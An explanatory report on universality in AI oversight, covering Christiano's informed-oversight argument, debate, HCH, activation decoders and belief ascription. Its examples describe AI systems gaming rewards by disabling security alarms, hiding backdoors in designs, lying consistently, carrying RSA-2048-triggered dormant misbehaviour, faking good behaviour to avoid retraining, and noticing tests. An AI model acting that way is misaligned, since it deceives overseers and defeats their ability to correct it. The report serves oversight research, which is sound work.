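# Universality in neural question answering: can one procedure answer every question about every model?

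## What the question asks

In research on AI oversight, a single method of answering questions would be universal if it could answer every question about what any AI model knows. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known definition of universality in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Nobody has yet shown that a method is universal, partly because universality is hard to define.

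Suppose a company trains a neural network to design computers, and the network proposes a new processor with billions of transistors. Before deciding whether to build it, an engineer wants to know whether the design contains a backdoor, a hidden way in for anyone who knows about it. The layout may be far too intricate for her to check by reading it, but since the network produced it, the answer may lie somewhere in the network's workings. If she can't extract that answer, she may approve a design she would otherwise have rejected. She also has many other questions, most of them unrelated. Will the chip overheat in a sealed case? Does it copy a competitor's circuit? Why is there a second clock? Would the network have proposed something else if its training had rewarded cheaper designs? She can't build a separate test for each question, because she doesn't know in advance which ones will matter.

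The engineer is an *overseer*, the person or system that evaluates a model's outputs and needs answers to do so. She wants an *answering procedure*, a fixed method that takes a question and a model (or facts about the model) and returns an answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) write such a procedure as a function, T: (M, q) ↦ E, where M is the model, q the question and E an explanation that answers it.

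In this report, "question answering" means finding out what information a particular network has. In most of machine learning, it means getting the right answer on a test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, proposes a way for a weak judge to resolve disagreements between stronger experts, and evaluates it on GPQA, SuperGPQA and HLE, three sets of expert-level questions. Those questions are about the world and have known answers. When the engineer asks "Does this contain a backdoor?", she wants to learn what the network has computed about the chip. She might not learn this even from a network that scores perfectly on every benchmark. A procedure that correctly reports "the network has no information on this" has answered her question, though the same reply would get no credit on a benchmark.

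### Networks, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that stay the same for every input once training ends. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its parameters and passes a new list to the next layer. Li, Guo and colleagues simplify this to x → h → y, from input through hidden representations to output. The network computes the numbers in the middle, called *activations*, afresh for each input.

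A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that Li, Guo and colleagues used as their main subject, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations in each list, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields about 131 million unlabeled activations.

Training sets the parameters. In the simplest version, a program shows the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes making a modern model as an industrial process in which simple update rules run for millions of steps over billions of parameters. No programmer writes the network's knowledge into it, so there is no record of where a given piece of knowledge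 is. The training data are still evidence about what the network learned, so some of the answering procedures that Christiano considers may consult them, and the questions may be about a network together with its training.

A much smaller program shows how a calculation can contain more than it outputs. The program tests whether a number is prime by trying divisors in order. Given 91, it tries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, finds that 7 divides 91 evenly, and prints "composite". It stores the 7 in memory but doesn't print it. Anyone who can read code can quickly find it there. The corresponding fact in the chip-designing network, if there is one, may not have a name or be stored in a single place.

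### Three demands in one word

"Universal" combines three separate requirements for an answering procedure. *Uniformity over questions* means the same procedure handles every question. *Uniformity over models* means the same procedure works on every model. *Completeness* means the answers include all the information the model contains. A procedure can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

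A decoder is a language model that researchers train to answer natural-language questions about activations. Earlier decoders had narrow jobs, such as answering questions about a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it) or describing its beliefs about the user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces decoders that take arbitrary questions. Its tests include extracting a secret word that a model hints at but never states, and detecting that later training made a model misaligned. One such decoder is uniform over questions in that it accepts all of the engineer's hundred questions, but it may not answer them fully, because a fact can be present in the activations without the decoder having learned to report it. It also can't be used on every model as it stands, because another network's lists of activations may have a different length, and the number in a given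 place may mean something else. When Li, Guo and colleagues paired a model with an explainer whose lists had a different length, they had to train an additional conversion for each layer.

Uniformity over models comes easily to a technique with the name activation patching. The experimenter runs a language model on "Paris is the capital of", then on "Rome is the capital of", and copies the activations at one layer and one token from the second run into the first. If the model's answer moves away from "France", those activations matter to the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues write the result as

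T_patch(M, x, ℓ, t) = d( M(x), M(x; h_{ℓ,t}(x) ← h_{ℓ,t}(x′)) ),

where x and x′ are the two inputs, ℓ is the layer, t is the token's position, the arrow stands for the replacement, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. The recipe is the same for any network whose activations one can read and overwrite. It answers one kind of question, though: whether changing this activation changes that output. The engineer cannot put "does this contain a backdoor?" to it, and most of what the model knows never comes up.

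A patient programmer can achieve completeness on the prime tester without either kind of uniformity. She reads the code to learn how it tests a number, runs it to get the result for a given number, and stops it halfway to see which divisor it has found. Together, these methods may well answer every question about the program. But each question needs its own method, and her notes are of no use for the next program.

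The most obvious procedure is to ask the model and believe the reply. It applies in the same way to every question and every model that converses in ordinary language, and it takes almost no effort. But it is incomplete. Christiano notes that asking in English would miss the beliefs of a native Spanish speaker, or of someone who was not answering honestly. Li, Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' explanations of their decisions systematically failed to describe the factors that had determined those decisions.

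Anthropic's more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way of turning the activations of its language model, Claude, into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of these readings showed signs that Claude believed it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The readings showed the same signs for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but for less than 1% of conversations with real users. These figures compare the readings only with what Claude volunteered, so they don't show how it would have answered a direct question. The readings can also be wrong. They sometimes include details that are not in the transcript, and Anthropic looks for themes in them and tries to corroborate these by other methods. Even so, the figures suggest that a model's own words don't cover everything its activations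 represent.

### Two candidates: HCH and debate

Two proposals are meant to keep the convenience of asking in plain language while yielding more information than a single reply. Both appear throughout the literature on universality.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure that Christiano described in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers subquestions exactly as that person would with the same kind of machine. The result is a tree of people who each handle a manageable piece of the question. For example, one considers whether the processor has a backdoor, others examine the memory controller or the random-number generator, and others examine parts of those. Nobody could run HCH as specified, but it serves as a limit that practical systems might approximate and as a test of how far human reasoning goes when people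 can divide it without end.

Debate replaces the tree with an argument between two AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system does best by exposing the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge follows only one line of argument through the whole tree of considerations, on the assumption that strong opponents will steer towards the deciding point. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving, Christiano and Amodei regard its truth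 in any given setting as an empirical matter.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, connected the two proposals in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). She said the goal is to extract everything the model knows, or else to create an overseer who knows it too. This goal is completeness, though she didn't call it that. She described debate as an efficient way to achieve it, related to the tree of questions and subquestions in HCH.

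Theory supports debate, with qualifications. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect players and a judge with limited computing power, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. They called this an analogy, and real debaters are not perfect players. In 2020 Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which one debater builds a false argument whose flaw the other cannot efficiently find.

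The current guarantees avoid that trap only for questions that split into subquestions in a stable way, meaning that a few wrong sub-answers do not overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that stands if most papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and in truth no majority does, then she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these when he picks at random from those she counted. If she says 50 out of 99, a single false entry can reverse the verdict, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose when Bob can show that her argument is this fragile. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box to query can do substantially better on this class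 of problems. These results do not show that the questions an overseer needs to ask will be stable.

### Why a definition has to come first

Completeness refers to "everything the model knows", but there is no agreed account of what a network knows. This makes it hard to treat the problem as one of engineering, where we build a better decoder or a better debate and measure the progress. Suppose that the chip-designing network's activations differ in a regular way between designs with a certain flaw and designs without it, but its written answers never mention the flaw. Whether it knows that the new processor has the flaw depends on what counts as knowing. If knowing means being able to say so, perhaps it does not. If it is enough that some pattern in the activations tracks the flaw, it does, but then it also knows countless facts about its input that it never uses. A stricter standard might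 require that the pattern influence which design the network proposes. These standards call for different tools, and an answering procedure could be complete by one of them and badly incomplete by another.

Engineers can proceed without settling this, and they do so by adopting an implicit definition. Anthropic counts a description of an activation as good if a second copy of the model can reconstruct the activation from the description alone. This is a workable test of whether the description leaves anything out, but not of whether it is true, as the invented details show.

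Adam Shimi, who wrote an exposition of Christiano's post in 2020, reads it as posing a problem of this sort. In his view, the task is to find a concept that captures a set of intuitions about fully understanding a computation, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem and the question of whether P equals NP start with an exact statement to prove. He treats the post's definition, ascription universality, as a partial solution. Roughly, it requires an answering procedure to be better informed than the model under every reasonable way of assigning beliefs to the model.

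The post supports Shimi's reading. Christiano calls the definition preliminary, says he chose an awkward name partly to keep a better one free for later, and says the biggest source of informality is what counts as a "reasonable" assignment of beliefs. But he expects the right definition to depend on what people want to do with it, so he proposes to refine it while exploring its applications rather than settling it first. If Shimi is right, a counterexample to the 2019 definition counts against that definition, but the problem remains.

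## Why oversight needs answers to arbitrary questions

Christiano mainly intends universality to solve a problem he calls *informed oversight*. An overseer uses reinforcement learning to train an AI agent (a model that takes actions). She gives each action a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. To score an action correctly, she needs to know whatever the agent knows about how good the action is. She may lack that knowledge even if she is more capable than the agent, because the agent may have learned a decisive fact while choosing the action that she didn't learn.

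Christiano's early example was plagiarism. An overseer asks for an original story, and the agent copies one from an obscure book. The agent needs only that one book, but to detect the copying, the overseer would have to compare the story with every book. So she may give the story a high score even if she is a better critic than the agent. If she knew what the agent knows, she could check the right book and lower the score.

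When a reader asked for an example with higher stakes, Christiano pointed to computer security. A network's owner wants an AI to protect the network, and gives it a high reward whenever no attack seems to have taken place. The AI searches for actions that will make the owner believe there was no attack. It could repel attackers, or it could switch off the alarms that would have revealed them. The owner can't tell which it did just by watching. Even if he sees every bit that crosses the network, he may learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks harmless can do a great deal of damage.

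An overseer can be more capable than an agent and still be unable to check its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives examples. One uses SHA-256, a standard function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The agent picks a string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies the function and hands over the result. The overseer wants outputs that come from an input beginning with 111. Being cleverer than the agent doesn't help her check this unless she can break the function, but if she learns x, she can check the output immediately.

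### The reward argument

Christiano argues that a universal overseer would solve this problem. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. The argument has three premises:

1. The overseer pays a reward equal to her own estimate of the action's value: r(a) = E_overseer[U(a)].
2. Of two actions, the agent takes the one with the higher reward.
3. We, the people who rely on the system, trust the overseer's estimate over the agent's and over our own.

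Suppose the agent chooses a₁ over a₂. By the second premise, a₁ has the higher reward. By the first, the overseer expects a₁ to be more valuable. By the third, we must expect this too. In symbols, with E for our own expectation,

E[ U(a₁) − U(a₂) | r(a₁) > r(a₂) ] = E[ r(a₁) − r(a₂) | r(a₁) > r(a₂) ] > 0.

The third premise justifies the equals sign because it lets us replace the true values with the overseer's estimates. Universality is supposed to establish this premise through a relation called epistemic dominance. We must still trust the overseer's estimates after learning what the agent believes. Otherwise, the agent's choice could itself be evidence that the overseer had missed something.

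Suppose the engineer buying a processor must choose between two designs, one with a backdoor and one without, and scores each from 0 to 1.

| Case | Her estimates (backdoored, safe) | Rewards paid (backdoored, safe) | Design the agent proposes | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not know about the backdoor | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | Backdoored | Third |
| She knows about it | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7 | Safe | None |
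| She knows, but a program that measures speed sets the reward | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | Backdoored | First |
| She knows, but the agent does not follow the reward | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7 | Backdoored | Second |

In the first case, the engineer rewards the agent according to her honest belief, and the agent chooses the option with the higher reward. But we shouldn't have trusted her estimate of 0.9, and we would have rejected it as soon as we learned what the agent had computed about the backdoor.

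A universal overseer fixes only the first case. The third is a realistic temptation because a well-informed overseer is expensive. Christiano thinks the expense is tolerable if she scores few enough of the agent's actions. If she costs ten times as much to run as the agent, for example, she should score fewer than a tenth of them. The fourth case can arise because reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the agent that earns the most reward, or because the agent meets a situation unlike any in its training.

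The argument also only compares the available actions, so if both designs had backdoors, the agent would propose the less harmful one. Its conclusion concerns expected outcomes, and actual outcomes may differ. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that if a backdoor in a proposed computer will work, a universal overseer will know about it. But he grants that a computation will sometimes trick the overseer by luck, when it relies on an assumption she considers silly but that turns out to be true.

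Christiano considers it good enough for a technique to remove people's reasons to expect something bad from AI, since those reasons are why they worry about it. Someone who searches through many computations for one that fools the overseer may find it, so he requires universality with respect to the whole process, including the search. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on our judgment, because people who trust their overseer too readily can accept the third premise as easily as people who trust her for good reasons.

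### Why a fixed list of questions fails

To set the reward, the overseer needs to know how good the action is, and any fact about the action might change that judgment. For the story, the relevant fact was the title of a book, and for the network it was the state of an alarm. We could put "Does this copy an existing book?" and "Are the alarms still on?" on a checklist, but only because we already know which facts mattered in these two examples.

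Training makes a checklist even less reliable. If the reward depends on a hundred checks, training favors actions that pass them, and a fault that none of them covers doesn't lower the agent's reward. An overseer can add a catch-all question such as "Is anything wrong with this design?" This covers faults she hasn't thought of, but the answering procedure must then be able to find any relevant fact the model has, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary.

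However, the overseer needs only the information the model has, which is less than a full account of how it works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the numbers by hand, yet he thinks the result probably contains no information that its user lacks. The overseer can't look only for facts about malice, though, because the agent that copied a story may have had no harmful aim beyond a high score.

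### Could caution or explanations replace knowledge?

In an exchange of comments, one reader asked Christiano why the overseer can't give a low score to any action she doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to her level, but she could become more capable later and train a better agent.

Christiano answered that some actions have good consequences for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who forbids these actions may not understand them until her agents are much more capable, and by then the agents will have found new actions that are even harder to explain. He described the same dilemma on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument from physics that you can't understand. You can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do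 for you. He also doubts that "only accept what you understand" is a clear rule, because every action has some consequences we understand and others we don't.

The reader then suggested that the overseer could approve whatever has worked before. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem, since the agent may know that an action only appeared to work. He conceded that people can't avoid reasoning this way, and that it creates the same risk even for an overseer who approves only actions whose good consequences she can foresee.

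Christiano's first objection to relying on the agent's own explanations is that an overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is *bad*, and an agent that wants approval has no reason to provide it. A comment on the Arbital entry contrasts two tasks. In the SHA-256 case, the agent can prove that its output is good by revealing x. In the other, the agent must produce a picture of a cat with no message hidden in the pixels. It could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing the message and how to read it, but even an honest agent has no short proof that a picture is clean, and a dishonest one can keep quiet. Debate, if it works, might draw out the negative arguments by giving an opponent a reason to make them. Christiano's second objection is that an agent may know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and a hint in words may not be enough to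 convey them.

The engineer had considered giving the agent a bonus for informative explanations. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this bonus conflicts with the reward for the proposal itself. In the engineer's example, the agent earns 0.9 if it proposes the backdoored chip and says nothing, but 0.1 plus the bonus if it explains the backdoor. The safe chip has nothing surprising to explain and earns about 0.7. The agent therefore does best to hide the backdoor if the bonus is below 0.8, and to build one and disclose it if the bonus is above 0.8, so no size of bonus makes the safe chip its best choice.

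Saunders proposes that the overseer score each action before she reads its explanation, but in light of all earlier explanations, and that she reward explanations only for information that is new to her. The first time, the agent earns 0.9 for the backdoored chip and a bonus for revealing the trick. The next time, she recognizes the trick, so the chip earns 0.1 with no bonus and the safe design scores higher. For this to work, an explanation has to help her recognize a class of tricks. Saunders notes that training would be harder, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once, and that an agent may learn to carry out a trick some time before it can explain how the trick works. The proposal does not address tricks that have no general explanation.

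Saunders's other proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is for an overseer who rarely catches the agent. It assumes that she can specify a set of possible hints, at least one of which would expose any given concealment. If she tries hints from the set, she will occasionally find the right one, and a large enough penalty can make up for how rarely this happens. Hiding the backdoor gains the agent 0.2 over the safe design, so if she catches it once in a thousand attempts, a penalty above 200 removes the incentive. If the true rate is one in a million, a penalty of 200 lowers the agent's average gain by only 0.0002, and it will keep hiding backdoors. She therefore needs a good estimate of how often she catches something she can't normally see. The agent also has to understand how the penalty works.

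Christiano argues that the overseer may miss something the agent has learned, even though she sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The reader doubted this point most persistently, because a lobbyist can mislead a politician by having more time and information, and the agent has no such advantage over the overseer. Christiano answers that the agent learns to reason about the world by training on a huge number of examples. The overseer can study the same examples, but nothing guarantees that her explicit methods will extract everything the training did. He sees access to the data as a reason to think informed oversight may be possible, but not as proof that the problem is already solved.

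Another participant, defending Christiano's side, accepted that the lobbyist is an imperfect comparison. He said he was unsure what would happen with a stronger overseer, and worried mainly because nobody had given a good argument that things would go well. His position matches the strength of the case, because the SHA-256 example proves that a more capable overseer *can* lack the decisive fact but doesn't establish how often this will happen with real agents.

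### Misbehavior that has not happened yet

Even a perfectly informed overseer knows only what the agent knows now. Christiano gives an example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody is known to have factored. A model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and then does as much harm as it can. It never sees them in training, so every action it takes there is good and deserves its high reward. If the overseer asks whether the model knows of anything wrong with its current action, the correct answer is no. The model needn't have any belief about what it will do later, because the rule may be stored in its parameters without affecting its present calculations.

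*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes one way such a model could arise. A model that learned how training works might behave well so that training doesn't change its other aims. Christiano wants a *worst-case guarantee* against this, an assurance that the model won't behave unacceptably on any input, including those nobody can produce today.

Christiano starts from adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training then corrects the model on those inputs. In the RSA-2048 case the adversary would fail, because it would have to factor the number to produce the dangerous input. Christiano therefore lets the adversary describe an input without constructing one. A description such as "the model sees the correct factors of RSA-2048" is a *pseudo-input*, and the overseer asks how the model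 would behave if the description were true.

The adversary needs limits too. If it could propose "a situation in which the model kills everyone", no model could pass, since the description already includes the bad behavior. The rules have to let the adversary describe every real danger while still allowing a safe model to pass every test, and nobody has shown how to write such rules.

Universality helps with this search but can't replace it. The overseer must still recognize unacceptable behavior when the adversary finds it, which is again the problem of informed oversight, and the adversary must understand the model well enough to know which descriptions to try. Current tools show a similar gap between detecting active dangers and finding dormant ones. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that activation oracles, the decoders that take arbitrary questions,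 may be able to detect when a malicious backdoor in a model has been triggered. Evans is less optimistic that they can find an inactive backdoor or identify its trigger.

### Planning with learned models of the world

So far the agent has learned directly from rewards. In model-based planning, a system instead learns a *world-model*, which predicts the results of each action, and a second component that evaluates those results. It then searches for the plan with the best predicted results. Christiano thinks this design needs universality in two places.

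One is the choice of a world-model. The system considers many candidate programs and gives more weight to those that predict well. A candidate might contain something like an agent with its own aims, which predicts accurately until the system relies on it and then gives a false forecast that steers the plan. Christiano suggests two defenses, both of which use HCH, the idealized tree of people. HCH could inspect the candidates and reject the malicious ones, because a universal HCH knows what a candidate is aiming at if the candidate itself knows. Alternatively, HCH could decide how plausible each candidate is before any data come in. If its judgment is better informed than any that a malicious candidate uses, the malicious candidate should predict less well than the system as a whole and so lose influence. Both defenses assume that HCH itself has no hidden aims, and HCH would have to check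 this.

Universality also matters in the step from prediction to value. Suppose the world-model is a detailed simulation of physics that represents a city as a vast list of particles and their positions. To judge a plan, the system has to find the people in that list and work out how they are doing. This requires universality, because any fact the simulation "knows" might affect the plan's value. Universality would also be sufficient if tracking every atom in a person's body counts as "knowing" whether she is happy.

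## What a computation can be said to believe

Whether the simulated city "knows" that its residents are happy depends on how we interpret it, and the same is true of what the chip-designing network knows about its processor. To settle such cases we need a *belief ascription*, a rule that assigns beliefs to a computation based on its outputs or its workings. *Towards formalizing universality* uses one simple rule for the answering procedure and a large, open-ended family of rules for C, the computation the overseer wants to question.

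### Asking

A simple rule for ascribing beliefs to an answering procedure is to ask it a question in a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length, and treat the answer as its belief. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and it replies "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we ascribe that belief to it. The procedure may also have beliefs that the language has no words for. These can still have consequences that we can ask about, and the answers let us infer something about the beliefs themselves.

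Christiano doesn't offer asking as a general account of belief, because it would miss a liar's beliefs. It suits the answering procedure because the overseer will rely on the procedure's replies. Information that the procedure never reports doesn't help her, so the rule correctly leaves it out.

The rule is less safe for the model she is questioning. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a criterion close to philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, by which a language model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when asked about P directly. Consistency rules out a lucky guess, but a model can also lie consistently, and by this criterion it would then believe its lie. *Did you lie* (2026) trained 13 models to lie and verified the beliefs they were hiding. Lie detectors did not reliably correct for the problem. Every detector that used activations or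 output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

### Reading beliefs from behavior and workings

Christiano therefore describes several other rules for C. Nobody needs to be able to carry them out, because they are meant to set the standard the answering procedure has to meet.

One rule is to treat C's answers as evidence and look for beliefs about hidden facts that would explain them. Suppose the chip-designing network predicts that a processor will overheat in a sealed case but not in a case with a fan. A belief about how much heat the processor gives off would explain both answers, even if nobody asked the network about it.

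We can also assume that C has a goal and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. For example, we can give a chess program a position, see which move it picks, and assume that it is trying to win. If it declines to take a rook, perhaps it believes that Black would win after the capture. From many such moves we might infer more general beliefs, such as that a pawn is worth three tempi (turns gained). But if we assume that the program is trying to play like a human, we would use the same moves to infer its beliefs about what a human would do.

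A different rule attributes knowledge to C according to which facts its output depends on. Christiano's example is a program that returns 1 when its input is 113327, which is prime. If the program would have returned 0 had the number been composite, then it "knows" that the number is prime. If it would only probably have returned 0, it knows that the number is probably prime. But 113327 could not have been composite, so applying the rule requires reasoning about an impossible situation, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make such reasoning precise. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. A processor's layout determines whether it contains a backdoor, so we can't consistently imagine the same layout without the backdoor.

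Finally, we can apply any of these rules to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions. If a system answers differently in Spanish and English, we can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it for each language. If part of C arranges data in memory for quick access, we can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of C will use the data.

### Why Christiano doesn't choose one rule

These rules can disagree about the same system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers found the layer that mattered most when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained that layer so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether it believed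 that the tower was in Rome depends on which of these outputs we try to explain.

Christiano thinks different rules would ascribe different beliefs even to a person, and he doesn't claim there is one correct answer about what that person "really" believes. He requires the answering procedure to be better informed than the computation C under *every* reasonable rule. This makes sense for oversight, because an engineer who committed to one rule might miss a backdoor that another would have revealed.

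This lets us ascribe beliefs even to very simple programs. One commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes that one format is better. Christiano was happy to allow such ascriptions. We could even say that the addition program has beliefs about which operations please God. Ascribing arbitrary beliefs to C doesn't make it harder to match, because we have no reason to trust them. C is hard to match only when the work it does makes its beliefs accurate.

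### The "hard work" test

Some rules would still make universality impossible. For example, a rule could spend a thousand years proving theorems and then ascribe them all to whatever program we are examining, so that even a pocket calculator would count as knowing a great deal of advanced mathematics. No answering procedure could match this knowledge, because its resources depend on the size of C, and a calculator is a very small C. Christiano considers a rule reasonable only if it does not do the "hard work" itself.

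Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter of January 2020 applies the test to a program that always says "Yes". If someone asks it whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it correctly answers a question that took mathematicians over three centuries to settle. But it would also say yes if someone asked whether the theorem is false. A rule that credited the program with only its correct answers would have to do the mathematics needed to identify them. Shah also considers two programs with opposite beliefs about whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. One of them must be right, but neither has a good reason for its belief, so he doesn't require a universal system to match them.

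A commenter raised a harder case, a theorem prover that generates random strings of symbols, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints the theorem when it finds one. Once it has printed a theorem, we can reasonably say that it believes it, because a proof that passes the checker is as good as any other, however inefficient the search. It is harder to say that the program believed the theorem before it found the proof, even if it was going to find it eventually. To know which theorems to ascribe, we would have to run the search ourselves, so our rule for ascribing beliefs would include the proof search.

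The test also excludes a rule that ascribes to a program every logical consequence of what it has stored. If a program stores the number RSA-2048, that information determines the number's two prime factors, but applying the rule to find what the program "knows" about them would require factoring the number. We can't forbid all inference, though. Chalmers points out that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs without further computation.

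The test is therefore a matter of degree, and Christiano doesn't say how much computation a rule may do. We might allow only rules that do less computation than C does. This would exclude a rule that factors RSA-2048 when the program only stores the number. The limit is harder to apply to the simulated city, where finding the people among the particles might take a lot of computation, yet the overseer may need to know how they are doing.

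### Can behavior reveal beliefs?

Philosophers have studied a similar problem under the name *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson, who named the problem in 1973, let his interpreter use only behavior. In 1974, David Lewis asked how we could work out a man's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words if we knew every physical fact about him. Daniel Dennett later developed a related approach, the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Christiano's chess rule resembles Davidson's and Dennett's approaches, while ascribing beliefs to parts of a computation requires the kind of information about a system's internals that Lewis allowed.

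Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments on Christiano's post that we can't deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs, because the system may not be rational. He based this on a result about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. If π is the agent's behavior, then the pair (p, R) explains it when

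p(R) = π.

If p is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, the equation holds for every reward function. So even complete knowledge of what an agent would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, but here this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any behavior whatsoever:

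- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of π and a few extra instructions. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much simpler than these. A realistic explanation would probably be more complex, because it would have to include the agent's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about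 what counts as rational or what people are likely to want, and that we can't get these from observation alone.

The same argument applies to beliefs. When a chess program moves its queen, it may want to win and believe the move is good, or want to lose and believe the move is bad. It may also reason so poorly that we can infer nothing from the move. Armstrong therefore says we are *prescribing* beliefs to the system when we think we are discovering them.

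This problem is less serious because the overseer only has to be better informed than C under each reasonable rule, not find C's true beliefs. She can easily improve on the belief that a winning move loses. Looking inside the program also helps, since we can see whether it searches for good moves or ignores its goal. Armstrong's objection still applies to the word "reasonable", because Christiano relies on unstated normative assumptions to decide which rules count.

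### A lookup table that copies a deceiver

Access to a system's workings doesn't always reveal the reasoning behind its outputs. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers an AI that is trying to deceive its programmers. A rule that ascribes beliefs only by examining internal reasoning would find beliefs that the AI doesn't state. Now suppose we record the AI's output for every possible input in a table. The table produces the same deceptive outputs but does no reasoning. The same rule would find no hidden beliefs in the table, and we might wrongly conclude that it is safe.

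Nobody expects a real AI to be an enormous table, but Hubinger thinks training could have a similar effect. In *distillation*, for example, a model learns to imitate a more powerful system. The powerful system might work out how to deceive people, and the model might learn its responses without learning the reasoning behind them.

Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to deal with, and that we can ignore any malicious reasoning that went into designing it when we compare it with an overseer. The process that produced the table may be much harder to match, and this process is what we should care about. Shah likewise concludes in his newsletter that the overseer must be universal with respect to all of training as well as the finished agent.

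Applying the primality rule to a table shows why this matters. Suppose the table returns 1 for 113327. Would it have returned 0 if the number had been composite? If we hold the table fixed, it would still have returned 1, so it doesn't know that the number is prime. If we include the program that filled in the table, the entry would have been 0, so the combined system does know.

Christiano's reply keeps the definition but makes it harder to satisfy. Training a network takes far more computation than running it once, so the overseer has to keep up with a much larger computation. Hubinger also warns that researchers could make every part of a finished network transparent and still lack a guarantee, because they would need to understand its training too.

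### Too many translations

Even with complete access to a network and its training, we still have to translate its internal states into sentences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that knowing which sentences are true isn't enough to determine what their words refer to.

Suppose a network monitors a vault, and a, b and c are three of its internal states. We can translate "the diamond" as a, "the vault" as b, and "is in" as a relation that holds between a and b. The sentence "the diamond is in the vault" is then true. We can also translate "the diamond" as b, "the vault" as c, and "is in" as a relation that holds between b and c. The sentence is still true, but "the diamond" now refers to the state that represented the vault in the first translation.

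This works for any rearrangement σ of the states. If I is our original translation, we get a new one by setting

I′(n) = σ(I(n)) for each name n, and

I′(P) = { (σ(x₁), …, σ(x_k)) : (x₁, …, x_k) ∈ I(P) } for each predicate P.

Exactly the same sentences are true under I′ as under I. We can also build an interpretation to fit any consistent story that needs no more objects than the network has states. We let the states stand for the objects and choose the relations so that every sentence in the story is true. Someone who trains a translator to agree with a human's answers may therefore get a translation under which the human's mistaken answers are also true.

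Such translations are a limited problem for Christiano's definition. If we choose a translation because it makes a list of known truths come out true, it fails the hard-work test because we supplied the knowledge ourselves, and if we choose one blindly, nobody has reason to trust the resulting beliefs. The problem is worse for whoever builds the answering procedure, because the engineer wants one answer about the backdoor and the procedure therefore has to settle on one translation.

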